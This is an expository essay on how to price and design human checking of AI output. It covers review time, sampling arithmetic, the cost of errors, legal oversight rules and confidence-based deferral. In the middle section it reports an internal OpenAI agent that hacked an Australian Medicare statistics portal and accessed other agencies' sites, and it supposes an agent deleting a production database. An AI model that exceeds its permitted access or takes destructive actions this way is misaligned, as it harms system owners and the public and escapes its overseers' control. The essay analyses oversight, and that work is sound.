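No definite test exists for a summary of a news story, but some people can check one in seconds. *I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes how the regional newspaper Bergens Tidende uses AI. Reporters write their own stories because the paper doesn't currently let AI do that. The AI then writes a short version of each finished story, and the reporter checks it before an editor does.

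The paper's development editor estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, and the editor's another minute or two. Writing the short version by hand takes a reporter three to five minutes. Together, the two checks take about a third of the writing time at their fastest, but at their slowest they take four minutes and may save no time, unless an editor would also have checked a version written by hand.

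These are one editor's estimates, not timed measurements, and Trattner discloses that the newspaper helps to fund his research centre. But his explanation is plausible. The reporter has just done the reporting, so she already knows what a right answer looks like. He contrasts this with a survey of 1,150 American employees, who said they spent nearly two hours dealing with each piece of AI-generated work that looked finished but wasn't. An office worker who receives such a document often has to learn the subject before she can judge it.

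The comparison isn't a fair test of expertise, because the office documents were longer. The newspaper's task is also so narrow that the AI may make fewer mistakes. The editor guesses one summary in ten needs a fix and says the AI almost never invents facts. Trattner says he cannot separate the effect of the narrow task from that of the knowledgeable checker.

Developers quoted in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* complain about programmers who take too little care with the AI-written changes they submit. If the programmer hasn't understood the change, the reviewer is the first person to think about it and has to do work that the programmer used to do.

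So the office can lower the cost of checking by choosing a checker who already knows the subject. The employee who ordered the goods can check the invoice faster than a clerk who has never heard of the supplier. It is harder to find such a checker for the research memo, since the managers asked for it because they didn't know the market.

### Long outputs

A long memo takes longer to check than a short one, but how much longer depends on how its errors arise. In *More Claims, Less Evidence*, Bańka and Chudziak (2026) work out how far a reader can trust a document after someone has checked some of its claims and found no errors.

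They assume that half of all documents are entirely right and that each of the others contains exactly two false claims, whatever its length. The reviewer picks claims at random and never misjudges one. If she checks b claims out of n, a bad document passes only when both false claims are among those she didn't check. The probability of that is

q = (n − b)(n − b − 1) ÷ (n(n − 1))

Half the documents are entirely right, and these always pass. If a flawed document passes with probability q, the probability that a passed document is entirely right is 1 ÷ (1 + q). For this to be at least 0.8, q can be at most a quarter. A reviewer who checks half the claims in a document with two false ones misses both about a quarter of the time, so she needs 5 checks for a document of 10 claims and 40 for one of 80. To raise the probability to 0.9, she needs 7 and 53.

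If a reviewer makes five checks however long the document is, her confidence in a document that passes falls from 0.82 when it contains 10 claims to 0.53 when it contains 80, barely above the 0.5 she started with. Over the same range, the share of documents that pass rises from 61% to 94%.

Bańka and Chudziak also simulated checks on sets of claims that other researchers had labelled true or false, and the results closely matched the formula. But the simulated reviewer took the right answers from the labels, so the match confirms the arithmetic but is little evidence of how well the formula applies to real reviewers or real AI documents.

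The result depends most on the assumption that a bad document has two false claims, whatever its length. If a fifth of its claims were false instead, perhaps because the AI relied on one unreliable source throughout, a bad document of 80 claims would have 16 false ones. By the same method, six checks rather than 40 would then be enough for a confidence of 0.8.

Now suppose that each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others. The reader then learns nothing about the other claims by checking one, so their confidence in the document depends only on the number of unchecked claims. With 22 unchecked claims, the probability that they are all right is 0.99²², or about 0.8. To reach that probability, a document of 10 claims would need no checks, and a document of 80 would need 58.

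A reviewer who knows that errors in the memos usually come from a bad source can check only a few claims from each source. If the errors are scattered, she has to check most of the document or accept being less confident in it. Bańka and Chudziak suggest either scaling the amount of checking with the number of claims or limiting the length of the output. Limiting the length is often easier. AI systems can write twenty pages as easily as two, but the managers may need only the ten claims their decision depends on.

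### Omissions and late answers

The arithmetic covers only the claims in the memo, so a reviewer who checks all 80 can still miss its worst fault. Leaving out the largest competitor, for example, doesn't make any sentence false. To notice the gap, she needs her own idea of what the memo should contain.

When the AI's summaries at Bergens Tidende go wrong, they usually either miss what the reporter considers the main point or have clumsy grammar. The reporter notices a missed point at once because she knows what the main point is, and anyone could spot the clumsy grammar.

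The office can list what every document of the same kind should contain. A lawyer with a list of the terms that every customer contract needs can check for a missing liability limit as quickly as for a wrong date. The list won't help with a term that only one customer's contract needs, and research memos differ too much for a list to cover most of what matters.

It also takes longer to find out whether some outputs were right than others. A programmer learns within seconds that code doesn't run, and a supplier who receives the wrong amount will probably complain within a month. If a memo recommends entering a new market, the office may wait years to learn whether that was good advice. If the memo recommends staying out, the office may never learn, because nobody can observe what would have happened. Even a failed launch doesn't prove the memo wrong, since the office may have carried out a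 good plan badly.

The reviewer can still compare the memo's figures with their sources today and look for gaps in the reasoning. But these checks show only that the memo is competent, and a competent memo can give bad advice. Catalini and colleagues argue that such work is dangerous because it is easy to fake. An AI system can produce persuasive prose or good quarterly figures long before anyone can see whether the strategy worked.

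When it takes a long time to learn whether an output was right, it is also hard to know how good the reviewer is. The clerk finds out about some of the errors she missed and can change how she checks, but someone who reviews strategy memos may spend a whole career with little evidence of what share of errors she catches.

### Does human checking limit growth?

Catalini and colleagues make the gap between producing and checking the centre of a theory of the whole economy. In their model, every task has a cost to automate and a cost to verify. The cost to automate falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost to verify is

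wage × time until the truth is known ÷ the checker's experience

Experience lowers this cost because an expert can spot problems before they happen. But experts also charge more. If a lawyer with twice her junior's experience needs half the time but charges three times as much per hour, her check costs 1.5 times as much. Catalini and colleagues think this may happen in the most demanding fields.

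A task is worth automating if the AI costs less than a human worker. It is affordable to verify if a check costs less than the firm's verification budget, which is the most the firm is willing to pay for one check. These two conditions divide all work into four zones, which the table illustrates with examples from the imaginary office.

| | Affordable to verify | Too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|
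| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone (entering invoices) | Runaway risk zone (strategy memos) |
| **Costly to automate** | Human artisan zone (repairing the heating) | Pure tacit zone (choosing a business partner) |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to verify. If AI can cheaply do 70% of tasks and people can afford to verify 50%, the gap is 20 percentage points. The runaway risk zone is the set of tasks that AI can do cheaply but people can't afford to verify. It may be larger than the gap, because people may be able to verify some tasks that AI can't do cheaply. If only 40% of tasks are both cheap for AI to do and affordable to verify, the zone is 30% of all tasks.

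Their argument that human verification limits growth has four premises:

1. The cost of having AI do a task falls towards zero as computing power grows.
2. AI output adds to real production only if people can afford to verify it. The rest uses up resources and builds up hidden risk.
3. Verification depends on human time and experience, which don't grow with computing power.
4. AI can't simply take over the verification, because an AI checker may share the blind spots of the AI it checks.

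If all four are true, people's capacity to verify sets a ceiling on useful output, however much AI produces.

The claim about falling production costs is broadly right, although production isn't always nearly free. At the company that He and colleagues studied, spending on one AI coding tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month within nine months. That is still only about $20 per pull request, little compared with the cost of an engineer's time.

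The claim that only verifiable output counts is too strong, because the office's marketing drafts are worth using unchecked when their errors cost an average of $1 each. The model has one figure for how well AI in general follows human intentions, but no error rate for each task. It therefore puts a system that is wrong once in a million cases in the same zone as one that is wrong half the time, if both cost the same to check.

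The study by He and colleagues also shows that a shortage of reviewers needn't hold back output. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout the study, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Human attention grew much more slowly than the number of changes, as the theory predicts, but most of the additional changes went into the company's shared code anyway. Catalini and colleagues expect firms to behave like this, partly because some of the losses fall on others. The study counted changes but couldn't measure their value, so we don't know whether the additional code was worth having.

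Open-source AI projects give weaker evidence of the same behaviour. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* found that people reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and that the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces. But weighting the results by contributor removes the difference, so a few very active people may account for it.

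The most important premise is that verification can't become much cheaper, though Catalini and colleagues don't treat its cost as strictly fixed. They prove that this cost limits the share of work that can be verified if institutions stay as they are, then list ways to lower it. Better records and monitoring can reveal errors sooner, and simulated practice can give people experience. AI reviewers can also lower the cost, but they may repeat the first AI's mistakes.

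In mathematics, Lean has replaced most of the work of confirming that a long proof is valid, leaving people with the much smaller job of reading the statement being proved. Checking could become easier in a similar way wherever people can write down in advance exactly what a right answer must satisfy. Nobody knows how to do that for strategy memos, so checking them still seems to take a lot of human work. Code is somewhere in between, because tests settle part of the question and a person has to judge the rest.

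The formula probably exaggerates the cost of checking work whose results take a long time to become known. It multiplies the checker's wage by the whole time until the truth is known, on the grounds that she is answerable for the outcome until then. But the office's lawyer spends the same morning checking a contract clause whether a dispute would arise next month or in ten years. The risk she carries in the meantime belongs mostly to the cost of error. Counting it as a cost of checking makes some long-term work look impossible to verify, even when a morning's reading would catch half the mistakes.

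Catalini and colleagues also argue that verification could become harder, because people learn to judge work by doing it, and fewer juniors will become experts if AI does the routine tasks. In *Seeing real value from AI*, Murray reports a finding that Catalini and colleagues cite from other researchers: employment among younger workers in jobs exposed to AI has fallen by around 16%. Any loss of expertise from this fall in hiring would appear only years later. Still, the Norwegian newspaper's example suggests that the worry is reasonable. Its reporters can check a summary in seconds because they still report and write the stories themselves. If the newspaper let AI do that too, the summaries would be just as easy to produce, but nobody in the newsroom could tell at a glance whether they were right.

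## How to count the cost of an error

So far the cost of error, L, has been a single figure, such as $500 for a wrong invoice. To estimate it, the office has to ask how severe the damage is, whether anyone can undo it, how long it goes on before someone notices, and who pays for it.

Suppose the office lets an AI agent tidy its file storage. The agent overwrites a scratch file, which holds temporary results that a program can reproduce in a minute. Later it deletes the production database, the live record of what every customer has ordered and paid. Each mistake takes up one line in the agent's log, and both may have the same cause, but the first costs about a dollar and the second might cost $200,000. Whether a deletion needs approval should depend on what the agent is about to delete, because an engineer who had to approve every deletion would mostly be reviewing scratch files.

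The newsletter lessclicks, which covers AI in office work, recommends first asking whether anyone can undo the result of a task. Staff can change an email while it is a draft but can't take it back once it is sent. Many mistakes can be partly undone. If the office pays the wrong supplier, it may recover the money after a few phone calls, so L is the cost of the calls plus the average amount the office doesn't recover.

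### What an undo option is worth

Suppose the agent makes 100 deletions a year in the production database, and one deletion in 5,000 is a mistake that costs $200,000. The average loss is $40 per deletion. The office could have an engineer approve each deletion, which costs $5 and catches 60% of the mistakes.

Alternatively, it could keep all deleted data for 30 days before erasing it, which would cost $2 per deletion. Staff notice nine out of ten mistakes within that time, because they look for an order and can't find it. Restoring the data costs $1,000. All these figures are invented.

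| Protection | Average total cost per deletion | Chance of a permanent loss in a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | $40.00 | 2% |
| Approval | $21.00 | 0.8% |
| 30-day undo | $6.18 | 0.2% |
| Both | $8.67 | 0.08% |

The undo option saves far more than the engineer's check does, and once the office has it, her check costs more than it saves. Nine mistakes in ten now cost $1,000 and the tenth still costs $200,000, so the average mistake costs $20,900. Her $5 check then saves only about $2.50 on average. The error rate at which it breaks even has risen from about one in 24,000 to one in 2,500.

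It is easier for staff to notice that something they need is missing than for the engineer to foresee the damage from one line of text. But if people consult a record only once a year, the 30 days for undoing a deletion will usually have run out before anyone notices the loss. Undoing the deletion is also impossible if the agent has permission to erase the stored copies.

### Time until discovery

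Many errors cost more the longer they last. If the AI system enters the wrong bank account for a supplier who receives $500 a month, the office loses $500 if the supplier complains after the first payment and $6,000 if nobody notices for a year. Finding these errors sooner lowers L, even if the system makes just as many mistakes.

In 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website, and nobody at the agency responsible for the site knew for 12 weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament. The agent was an internal one researching medical spending, and it lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. On 19 June it tried and failed to get non-public data from one health agency. It then hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance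 scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review of billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed Services Australia, which runs the portal, at its inbox for security tips from the public. Staff saw the message the next afternoon and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. Other intruders could presumably have used the weakness until someone fixed it.

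The direct damage seems to have been small. OpenAI told the agency it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records or passwords, or deleted anything. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said nobody believed at that stage that the agent had accessed personal information (SBS News, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*, 2026).

### Errors that arrive together

An average cost also doesn't show whether errors come one at a time or all at once. Suppose the office pays 1,000 invoices a month, gets 2% of them wrong and loses $500 on each error. If the errors are independent, there will be about 20 a month, and more than 35 would be very unusual, so the office can budget for a loss of roughly $10,000 a month.

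Now suppose that each month there is a 2% chance of a faulty model update that sends every payment to the wrong account. In a month when that happens the office loses $500,000, and in other months it loses nothing. The average loss is still $10,000 a month. But if the office has only $100,000 in the bank, this system has a 38% chance of bankrupting it within two years.

The total may exceed $500,000, because a clerk who can chase 20 payments in a week can't chase 1,000. But the office will probably find out sooner, because 1,000 unpaid suppliers are hard to overlook.

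Checking a few invoices after every update is very worthwhile here, as it was for the 50 invoices in a new layout. The office can also limit how many invoices the system pays each day. At 50 a day, a fault that someone notices after two days costs $50,000, which the office can survive.

The Medicare breach may have been one of several related errors. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for its models' unauthorised access to Australian government websites during internal training and evaluation in June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that the sites belonged to four agencies. If the models behaved this way because of how OpenAI trained or tested them, treating the incidents as separate accidents would understate the chance of another.

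### Rare and extreme losses

Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Albanese later called the direct implications of the Medicare breach minor, but added that there might be more serious ones in other areas. He was right to separate the two, because L is an average over all the possible consequences of that kind of error. Suppose 99 out of 100 break-ins each cost $50,000 in staff time and the other one costs $100 million. The average is about $1.05 million, but someone who had seen a dozen break-ins would probably estimate it at $50,000.

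With losses like these, the expected loss depends mostly on a guess at the probability of an event that nobody has observed. If the true chance of the $100 million loss is one in 1,000 instead of one in 100, the expected loss falls to about $150,000. The office might not exist long enough to gather the evidence needed to tell which probability is right.

Some organisations therefore set a hard limit on the probability of disaster. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the chance of a catastrophic system failure in an airliner to about one in a billion per flight hour. Suppose the office decides that the chance of permanently losing production data must stay below 0.1% a year. With the undo option alone, the chance is 0.2%, so the office also needs the engineer's approval, even though this raises its average costs by about $250 a year.

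People who prefer expected loss object that such a limit is arbitrary. To stay below 0.1%, the office might have to spend heavily to cut the probability from 0.11% to 0.09%, but would have no reason to spend anything to cut it from 0.09% to 0.01%. The limit also doesn't remove the guesswork, because the office still has to estimate the probability.

The argument for a limit is strongest when the loss would end the organisation. Average costs are a good guide for an office that makes the same bet many times, because gains in good months cover losses in bad ones, but a bankrupt office can't recover its losses this way. A limit also means the office doesn't have to estimate the cost of the disaster, which makes it harder for a manager who dislikes checks to avoid them by choosing a lower value for L.

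In the deletion example, the results of the two methods are closer than they seem. If losing the database would close the office, $200,000 is too low for L. Once L is above about $408,000, using both protections is also the best choice by expected loss. The hard limit is most useful when nobody can justify any figure for L. The office can then rule out the options that exceed the limit and choose the cheapest of the rest.

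The limit should apply to all the agent's work over a year, because a tiny risk per action adds up. *Flow-by-Flow* makes a similar point about fields such as patent examination and peer review, where the absolute number of serious failures is what matters. If the office's agent became twice as reliable but made three times as many deletions, the yearly chance of a permanent loss would rise by half.

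Human checks are a rather weak way to meet a strict limit. Even a reviewer who catches 90% of errors makes a disaster only ten times less likely. If the office needs a thousandfold reduction in that risk, it should probably take away the agent's permission to delete production data.

### Losses that fall on other people

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. According to the chatbot, customers could travel first and apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Its answer linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund.

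In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, of which C$650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website.

Moffatt bore the loss until that ruling, 15 months after the chat. Many people would have given up much earlier. If most misled customers give up, an airline has less reason to check its chatbot's answers than if it had to pay for every mistake.

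Suppose a wrong answer costs $500 in all, but the company reimburses only one misled customer in ten, so it bears $50 of the loss on average. If a check costs $3 and catches 70% of errors, the break-even error rate counting everyone's losses is $3 ÷ (0.7 × $500), or 0.86%. If the company counts only its own losses, the rate is $3 ÷ (0.7 × $50), or 8.6%, which is ten times too high.

If 2% of the answers are wrong, a check saves $7 in total, more than twice its cost. But it saves the company only 70 cents, so a company that cares only about its own costs will skip it. If a company bears a share b of the loss, its break-even error rate is the break-even rate for the total loss divided by b. If its share in this example were below 0.86%, checking would cost the company more than it saved even if every answer were wrong.

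Courts could correct this by multiplying the damages. If one victim in ten claims, a tenfold award would make the company bear the full loss on average, and Air Canada would have owed Moffatt about C$6,500 in damages. But nobody knows how many victims never claim.

The Australian government is planning other ways to put more of the loss on AI companies. It wants a regulator that can impose significant penalties, including on companies that don't quickly report cybersecurity incidents. It has also accepted a recommendation to consider criminal law reforms, which could include an offence for a company whose model does harm that the company failed to take reasonable steps to prevent. Penalties for slow reporting would directly address the 12-week delay, and would be worthwhile even if they didn't reduce how often companies' models broke into websites.

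### Should the law require oversight anyway?

Lawmakers can also require human oversight regardless of a company's own calculation. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does this for high-risk systems. In the European Commission's current text, the aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These risks fall mostly on people outside the company, and the company is likely to undercount them.

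The duty falls first on the provider, usually the company that develops the system. It must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively during use. The provider must build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the organisation that uses it, or both. A company therefore can't comply just by telling a clerk to look at the output. The measures can include built-in limits that the system cannot override, according to *Recital 73* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

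The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed these duties without changing the wording of Article 14. A guide on the independent site euaiact.com, also called *Digital Omnibus on AI*, compares the old and new dates. For the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, the duties now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI that is a safety component of products such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. The stated reason for the first delay was that technical standards and the bodies that assess compliance were not ready.

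Ben Green raised a more basic objection to such rules in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 policies and argued that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight they require, since reviewers often fail to notice when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies can do harm, because promising human oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms and for agencies and vendors to escape blame.

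Suppose a benefits agency has an AI system that wrongly refuses 5% of applicants, at a cost of $4,000 to each of them. Without oversight, the average harm is $200 per application, and the agency would probably reject the system. If the agency assumes that reviewers will catch 90% of the errors, it expects only $20 of harm per application and adopts the system. If the reviewers catch only 20%, the harm is $160. The reviewers have then reduced the harm by $40 per application, but the agency might not have used the system at all without them.

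Green would make agencies justify using an algorithm at all and give evidence that the proposed oversight works, then submit both to public review. In effect, they would have to measure the detection rate before relying on the oversight. Article 14 requires that overseers be able to understand a system's limits, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch.

One reply to Green is that oversight also makes somebody answerable. If a named official must approve each refusal, an applicant knows whose decision it was, and the official has a reason to take care. But the tribunal held Air Canada responsible without any human reviewer to blame, so the law can hold an organisation to account without putting a person in the process. A reviewer with no time or authority may make accountability worse. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a reviewer a "moral crumple zone", a person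 who takes the blame for a system they don't really control.

The other reply is based on the right to contest a decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people this right, and the right to human intervention, when an organisation makes certain important decisions about them by purely automated means. On this view, someone who loses a benefit is entitled to put her case to a person who can understand it and change the result, even if that person is no more accurate than the machine on average.

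Green's objection is weaker against this reply. Unlike a reviewer who approves hundreds of refusals a day, one who hears a complaint knows what the applicant thinks is wrong, and may see evidence that the system never had. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, which made the error easy to establish.

A right to contest a decision helps only people who realise the decision was wrong and have time to pursue it. It also works only if the harm can still be undone. A tribunal can refund an air fare 15 months late, but an applicant who loses her home after being wrongly refused a benefit may not get the home back. For decisions like hers, lawmakers have good reason to require a check before a refusal takes effect, as long as the agency can show that its reviewers catch enough of the errors.

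## Using the AI's confidence to choose what people check

So far the office has used one error rate, 2%, for all its invoices. Suppose that 720 of a week's 800 invoices are typed and the AI system gets 0.5% of them wrong, while the other 80 are photographs of handwriting and it gets 15.5% of those wrong. The average is still 2%. Checking all 800 saves $3,200 after paying for the checks. Checking only the 80 handwritten ones saves $4,100, because a check on a typed invoice costs $3 and prevents an average of $1.75 in losses.

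The office could also estimate p for each invoice, using a score of how confident the AI is in its answer. In *selective prediction*, a model answers only when its confidence is high enough. Passing the other cases to a person or a stronger checker is called *deferral*. *Coverage* is the share of cases accepted without a human check.

### Estimating the chance of error in one case

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for every token that could come next. The simplest confidence scores use these probabilities. One is the token margin, the gap between the two highest probabilities. If the system gives the digit 4 a probability of 97% and the digit 9 a probability of 2%, its entry is probably more reliable than if the figures are 55% and 40%.

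Another method, called *self-consistency*, is to ask the AI the same question several times and count how often its answers agree. Having it read an invoice ten times costs about ten times as much as having it read the invoice once. *Semantic entropy* is a variant that groups answers with the same meaning and measures how spread out the answers are across the groups.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compared six scores on eight datasets, using fairly small open models. On seven of the datasets, self-consistency was the best score, ranking a right answer above a wrong one between 60% and 82% of the time, where 50% is chance. The token margin was close to chance on most of those seven. But it was the best score, at 82%, on the eighth, which involved copying information into labelled fields and is the task most like reading invoices.

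To decide whether a check is worth $3, the office also needs the AI's confidence scores to be *calibrated*, meaning that answers with 99% confidence are right 99% of the time. Raw scores often aren't calibrated. In Kotte's tests, average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, while average error ranged from 3% to 80%. The models were most overconfident where they were most often wrong.

Labelled cases, meaning cases with known answers, can help correct this. Li (2026), in *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model*, trained a model to read reports of medical trials and say whether a treatment significantly raised an outcome, lowered it or did neither. Li then used *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number chosen using labelled cases. This makes the probabilities less extreme without changing which answer ranks first. On 1,218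 test questions, it cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 3.7 percentage points to 1.7.

### Chow's rule

Given a calibrated probability of error, Chow's rule from 1970 says when to withhold an answer. Accepting the answer costs p × L on average. Withholding it costs c, the cost of having someone else settle the case. So the system should withhold the answer if p × L is greater than c, or

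p > c ÷ L

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual textbook form. An error costs 1, withholding an answer costs some c below 0.5, and the system answers only if its most likely answer has a probability above 1 − c. The limit of 0.5 makes sense when there are two possible answers, because the likelier one has at least an even chance of being right. Answering then has an expected cost of at most 0.5, so withholding would never be worthwhile if it cost more than that.

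For the office's invoices, c ÷ L is $3 ÷ $500, or 0.6%, so the system should pay an invoice without a check only if it is at least 99.4% confident. This assumes that the clerk catches every error. Her detection rate is 0.7, which raises the acceptable chance of error for each invoice to about 0.86%, the same as the break-even error rate from before.

These thresholds require very precise confidence scores. Scores of 99% and 99.5% lead to opposite decisions, so even Li's average gap of 1.7 percentage points would be too large for the office.

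### The risk-coverage curve

A *risk-coverage curve* shows what the office would gain by withholding more answers. To draw one, the office sorts the labelled cases by confidence score, highest first, and plots the error rate among the accepted cases at each level of coverage. If the score is useful, the error rate falls as coverage falls.

Li's model got 89 of the 1,218 test questions wrong (7.3%). When the most confident 80% of its answers were accepted, 25 of those 975 answers were wrong (2.6%). The 243 withheld answers contained the other 64 errors, so a person who checked only that fifth would see 72% of the errors. A random fifth would contain about 18 errors, or 20%.

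The most confident 35%, or 427 answers, contained no errors. This doesn't prove that such answers are always right. If the true error rate were 0.7%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no errors in 427 answers.

The curve shows the average error rate over all accepted cases, but the office has to decide whether to accept the next case. Between 35% and 80% coverage, Li's model answered 548 questions and got 25 wrong, an error rate of 4.6%. The average of 2.6% therefore understates the risk of accepting these answers.

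### Setting a threshold on labelled cases

Suppose the manager wants fewer than 1% of the invoices paid without a check to be wrong. The office has 1,000 past invoices with known correct entries. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a procedure for choosing the threshold:

1. Choose a short list of possible thresholds before looking at the results.
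2. Run the system on the labelled invoices, recording its confidence and whether each entry was right.
3. For each threshold, count the accepted invoices and the errors among them.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate, to allow for luck.
5. Use the threshold that accepts the most invoices while keeping the bound below 1%. If none does, report that the target is unattainable.

To be 95% sure of the result, the office divides the 5% risk of a mistake among its thresholds. With five thresholds, each gets 1%. Each threshold's upper bound is then the error rate at which the office would have only a 1% chance of seeing as few errors as it did. The counts below are invented.

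| Minimum confidence | Invoices accepted | Errors | Observed error rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 300 | 0 | 0% | 1.5% |
| 99.5% | 500 | 0 | 0% | 0.92% |
| 99% | 700 | 1 | 0.14% | 0.94% |
| 95% | 900 | 7 | 0.78% | 1.8% |
| None | 1,000 | 20 | 2% | 3.3% |

The office should set the threshold at 99%. The strictest threshold let through no errors, but it still fails because 300 invoices are too few to rule out an error rate above 1%.

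Lowering the confidence threshold from 99% to 95% adds 200 invoices, which contain six errors. That 3% error rate is above the break-even rate of 0.86%, so the added invoices are well worth checking, even though the observed error rate across all 900 invoices at the 95% threshold is below both the target and the break-even rate.

Dong and Shinnou prove that, with at least the stated probability, the procedure either finds no threshold or finds one that meets the target. That probability is over random draws of the labelled sample. In their experiments, they tried every score in the sample as a threshold without dividing the risk, which the proof doesn't cover, but the results were mostly good. One older model got 8.8% of trivia questions wrong. With a 5% error target, the procedure kept 62% of the model's answers on average, and 4% of those were wrong. Another model got 41% of common-sense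 questions wrong, and no threshold met the 5% target in any of 100 trials.

### What conformal risk control can't certify

*Conformal risk control* methods use labelled cases to keep an error measure below a target. They need a score that ranks the cases usefully, but the score doesn't have to be calibrated. They assume that future cases come from the same source as the labelled ones and make no assumption about how errors are distributed.

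They also can't make a poor model good. Kotte gives a formula for the smallest share of answers that any such method must withhold. If the error rate is p and the target is t, the share is

(p − t) ÷ (1 − t)

Even if every withheld answer is wrong, a model with a 24% error rate must withhold 15.6% of its answers to lower the error rate among the rest to 10%. Li's model had to withhold at least 4.9% to go from 7.3% to 2.6%. It actually withheld 20%, because 179 of the 243 withheld answers were right. A better confidence score could bring that share closer to 4.9%.

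The guarantee also holds only on average, not for each kind of case. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) set a threshold using equal numbers of easy, medium and hard science questions, with an error limit of 10%. They then tested it on a set in which half the questions were hard. One model's error rate exceeded the limit in 47% of trials, but in none when each level of difficulty had its own threshold. Salem and colleagues had defined difficulty by the model's own confidence, which might have exaggerated the problem, but the single threshold still failed in 31% of trials when they used another model's confidence.

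Their method for protecting every group, which certifies all the groups at once, cut that model's coverage from 85% to 48%, even when the mix of questions stayed the same.

Changing the instructions can raise the error rate as much as a change in the cases. When Salem and colleagues asked the same model to reason step by step but kept the old threshold, the error rate among accepted answers rose from 7.3% to 20.3%. Setting a new threshold on examples with the new instructions lowered the error rate to 6.7%, but the model then answered only 36% of the questions, compared with 87% originally. The office should therefore treat its threshold as out of date whenever someone edits the prompt or the vendor updates the model.

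Using a threshold on a different task is even riskier. Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another in 16 tests, and in 14 of them the error rate among the answers that weren't withheld exceeded the 10% target. The new datasets were very hard, with overall error rates of at least 40%, so meeting the target would have required withholding at least a third of the answers even if the confidence score had ranked every wrong answer below every right one.

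### Learning to defer

Chow's rule assigns a fixed cost to asking a person, but a person is better at some cases than others. *Learning to defer* accounts for this difference. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the approach to 2018 work by David Madras and colleagues. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) states that a fixed model should defer to an expert if the model's expected loss exceeds the expert's by at least the cost of asking.

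Suppose an error costs $500, and the system has a 30% chance of misreading a smudged invoice. The clerk, who sees the same photograph, has a 28% chance. If her reading replaces the system's, asking her saves 2% of $500, or $10, on average. Another invoice is legible, but the supplier agreed to a lower price by phone. The system has a 6% chance of entering the wrong amount, while the employee who placed the order has a 1% chance. Asking him saves $25 on average, even though the system is much more confident about this invoice than about the smudged one.

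He does better because he has information that isn't on the invoice. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) uses this to explain how a person can beat even the best possible prediction from the model's data. It also suggests asking, when designing a review process, what the reviewer will know or be able to look up that the AI system didn't have.

The checker in Li's study lacked such an advantage. Li passed the small model's least confident answers to Gemma 4 31B, a larger general-purpose model without special training for the task, and used Gemma's answers instead.

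| Share of answers deferred | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 92.7% |
| 10% | 93.4% |
| 20% | 91.7% |
| 50% | 87.7% |

Deferring a tenth of the answers may have helped slightly, though the eight extra right answers could be luck. Deferring a fifth lowered accuracy. Those 243 questions were hard for both models, and Gemma got only 69% of them right, compared with 74% for the small model. Across the whole test, Gemma was right on only 37 of the 89 questions the small model got wrong, so even a perfect rule for choosing what to defer would have raised accuracy only to 95.7%.

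The checker here was another AI system, but the same calculation applies when a person's answers replace the model's, as in the river-temperature study. A reviewer who can leave a doubtful answer unchanged has fewer chances to do harm.

The main practical difficulty is measuring which cases people judge better than the AI. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) studies a system that has to learn this from delayed human feedback on only some cases. If the office never sends legible invoices to the employees who placed the orders, it won't find out how many errors those employees would have caught.

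### Risky cases and cases where review helps

A reviewer may also recognize that an answer is wrong without being able to fix it. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a review queue should account for this.

The study used 720 answers built from public data on financial reports and scientific claims. Half were right, and the rest contained planted errors of five kinds: a changed number, a reversed direction ("rose" for "fell"), an unsupported addition, an overstated scope, and a conclusion that didn't match the evidence. The right and wrong answers were similar in style, so a method couldn't succeed just by flagging longer or more assertive answers.

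One queue ranked the answers by how likely they were to be wrong. The other ranked them by *review value*:

chance of error × ease of repair × severity ÷ cost of review

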